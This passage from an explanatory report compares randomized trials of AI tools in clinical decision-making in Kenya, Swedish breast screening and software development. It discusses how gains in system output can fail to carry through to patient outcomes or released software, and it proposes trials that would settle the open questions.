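Better decisions by clinicians may not improve patients' outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, pointed out that many illnesses seen in primary care clear up by themselves. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, for whom a better decision might have mattered most. Because the trial began four days after the first study ended, some officers in the control group may already have used the tool and learned from it.

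No serious adverse event was linked to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. In an unplanned analysis, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost about $0.04.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The results were better in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read the highest-risk ones.

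Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that radiologists with AI had to make 44% fewer readings.

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that women benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include cancers that the screening missed. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' work without making screening worse, but it does not yet show that fewer women die.

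Several steps that failed in the Oxford trial were easier here. The software received a complete image instead of a patient's description, and a specialist interpreted its output as part of a fixed routine. Suspicious results prompted further tests, so a false alarm did not lead directly to treatment.

### From code to software that people use

Software development has a similar chain, from writing code to releasing a product that people want. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers did for open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

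In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Some developers had refused to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI, so METR thought the results probably understated the benefit. The slowdown in the first trial is a poor guide to current tools, but the developers' misjudgement of it is still a good reason not to rely on users' impressions.

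In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But developers under such an order may also split their work into smaller changes, so the doubling may overstate the increase in useful software.

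Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Testing, review and decisions about what to build may have limited the number of releases, and a release attracts users only if it offers something they want.

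### How the studies compare

| Study | Compared with | Who used the output | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Usual sources, such as web search | Members of the public | Condition and course of action | Worse on conditions, no clear difference on action |
| Rheumatology trial | Students without an LLM | Medical students | Correct diagnosis | Much better |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians without the tool | Clinical officers | Errors in records | Fewer errors |
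| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians without the tool | Clinical officers | Treatment failure | No clear difference |
| Swedish trial | Two radiologists | Radiologists | Cancers detected and interval cancers | More detected, no clear difference in interval cancers |
| METR, 2025 | The same developers without AI | Experienced developers | Time per task | Slower |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Work without AI | Developers | Activity, releases and downloads | Large gain in activity, smaller gain in releases |

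The choice of comparison matters because a system can fall far short of its benchmark score and still be useful. The Oxford chatbots lost much of their accuracy in conversation, but it matters more to a health service that they did no better than people's usual sources. The Swedish software was compared with two specialists, so its 7-point rise in detection is more impressive than it looks.

The clearest gains were in outcomes close to the system's output, such as a diagnosis or a rated note. The Oxford and software studies directly measured a loss of benefit between the system's output and the final outcome, but the Kenyan trial did not. Its best estimate was 23% lower odds of treatment failure, which is no smaller than the 16% fall in diagnostic errors. The treatment failure estimate was much less precise because failure was rare.

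Trained users did better than the public in these studies, except for the experienced developers studied in 2025. This fits the idea that expertise helps people use an AI system's output, but the studies also differed in their tasks, models and comparators. None gave trained and untrained users the same system and cases.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that good AI output does not guarantee good results, and that much of the benefit can be lost when untrained people have to give the system the facts and interpret its reply. It is not yet known whether AI advice to clinicians improves patients' health.

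### Trials that would settle more

The cheapest useful trial would repeat the Oxford study with current models. Researchers could compare an ordinary chatbot, one that must ask questions before advising, one that must end with one clear recommendation, and a search engine. If asking questions made the chatbot mention more relevant conditions but participants still chose badly, the remaining problem would be how it presents its advice. With about 800 independent responses per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 43% to 50%.

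Researchers could separate the effect of users' medical training from that of the task by giving the same chatbot and scenarios to members of the public, nurses and doctors, with a control group for each. If the chatbot helped nurses but not the public, a clinic would have good reason to give the chatbot to its nurses instead of putting it on its website.

Answering the Kenyan question would require either many more patients or patients at higher risk. If treatment normally failed in 10% of patients, a trial of about 8,500, slightly smaller than the one Agweyu and colleagues ran, could detect the same odds ratio of 0.77, assuming similar clustering. Researchers could enrol infants with a fever or adults with several long-term illnesses, for example, if their failure rate really was that high. A clear benefit would justify the tool for those patients, but its effect on people with colds would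 still be unknown.
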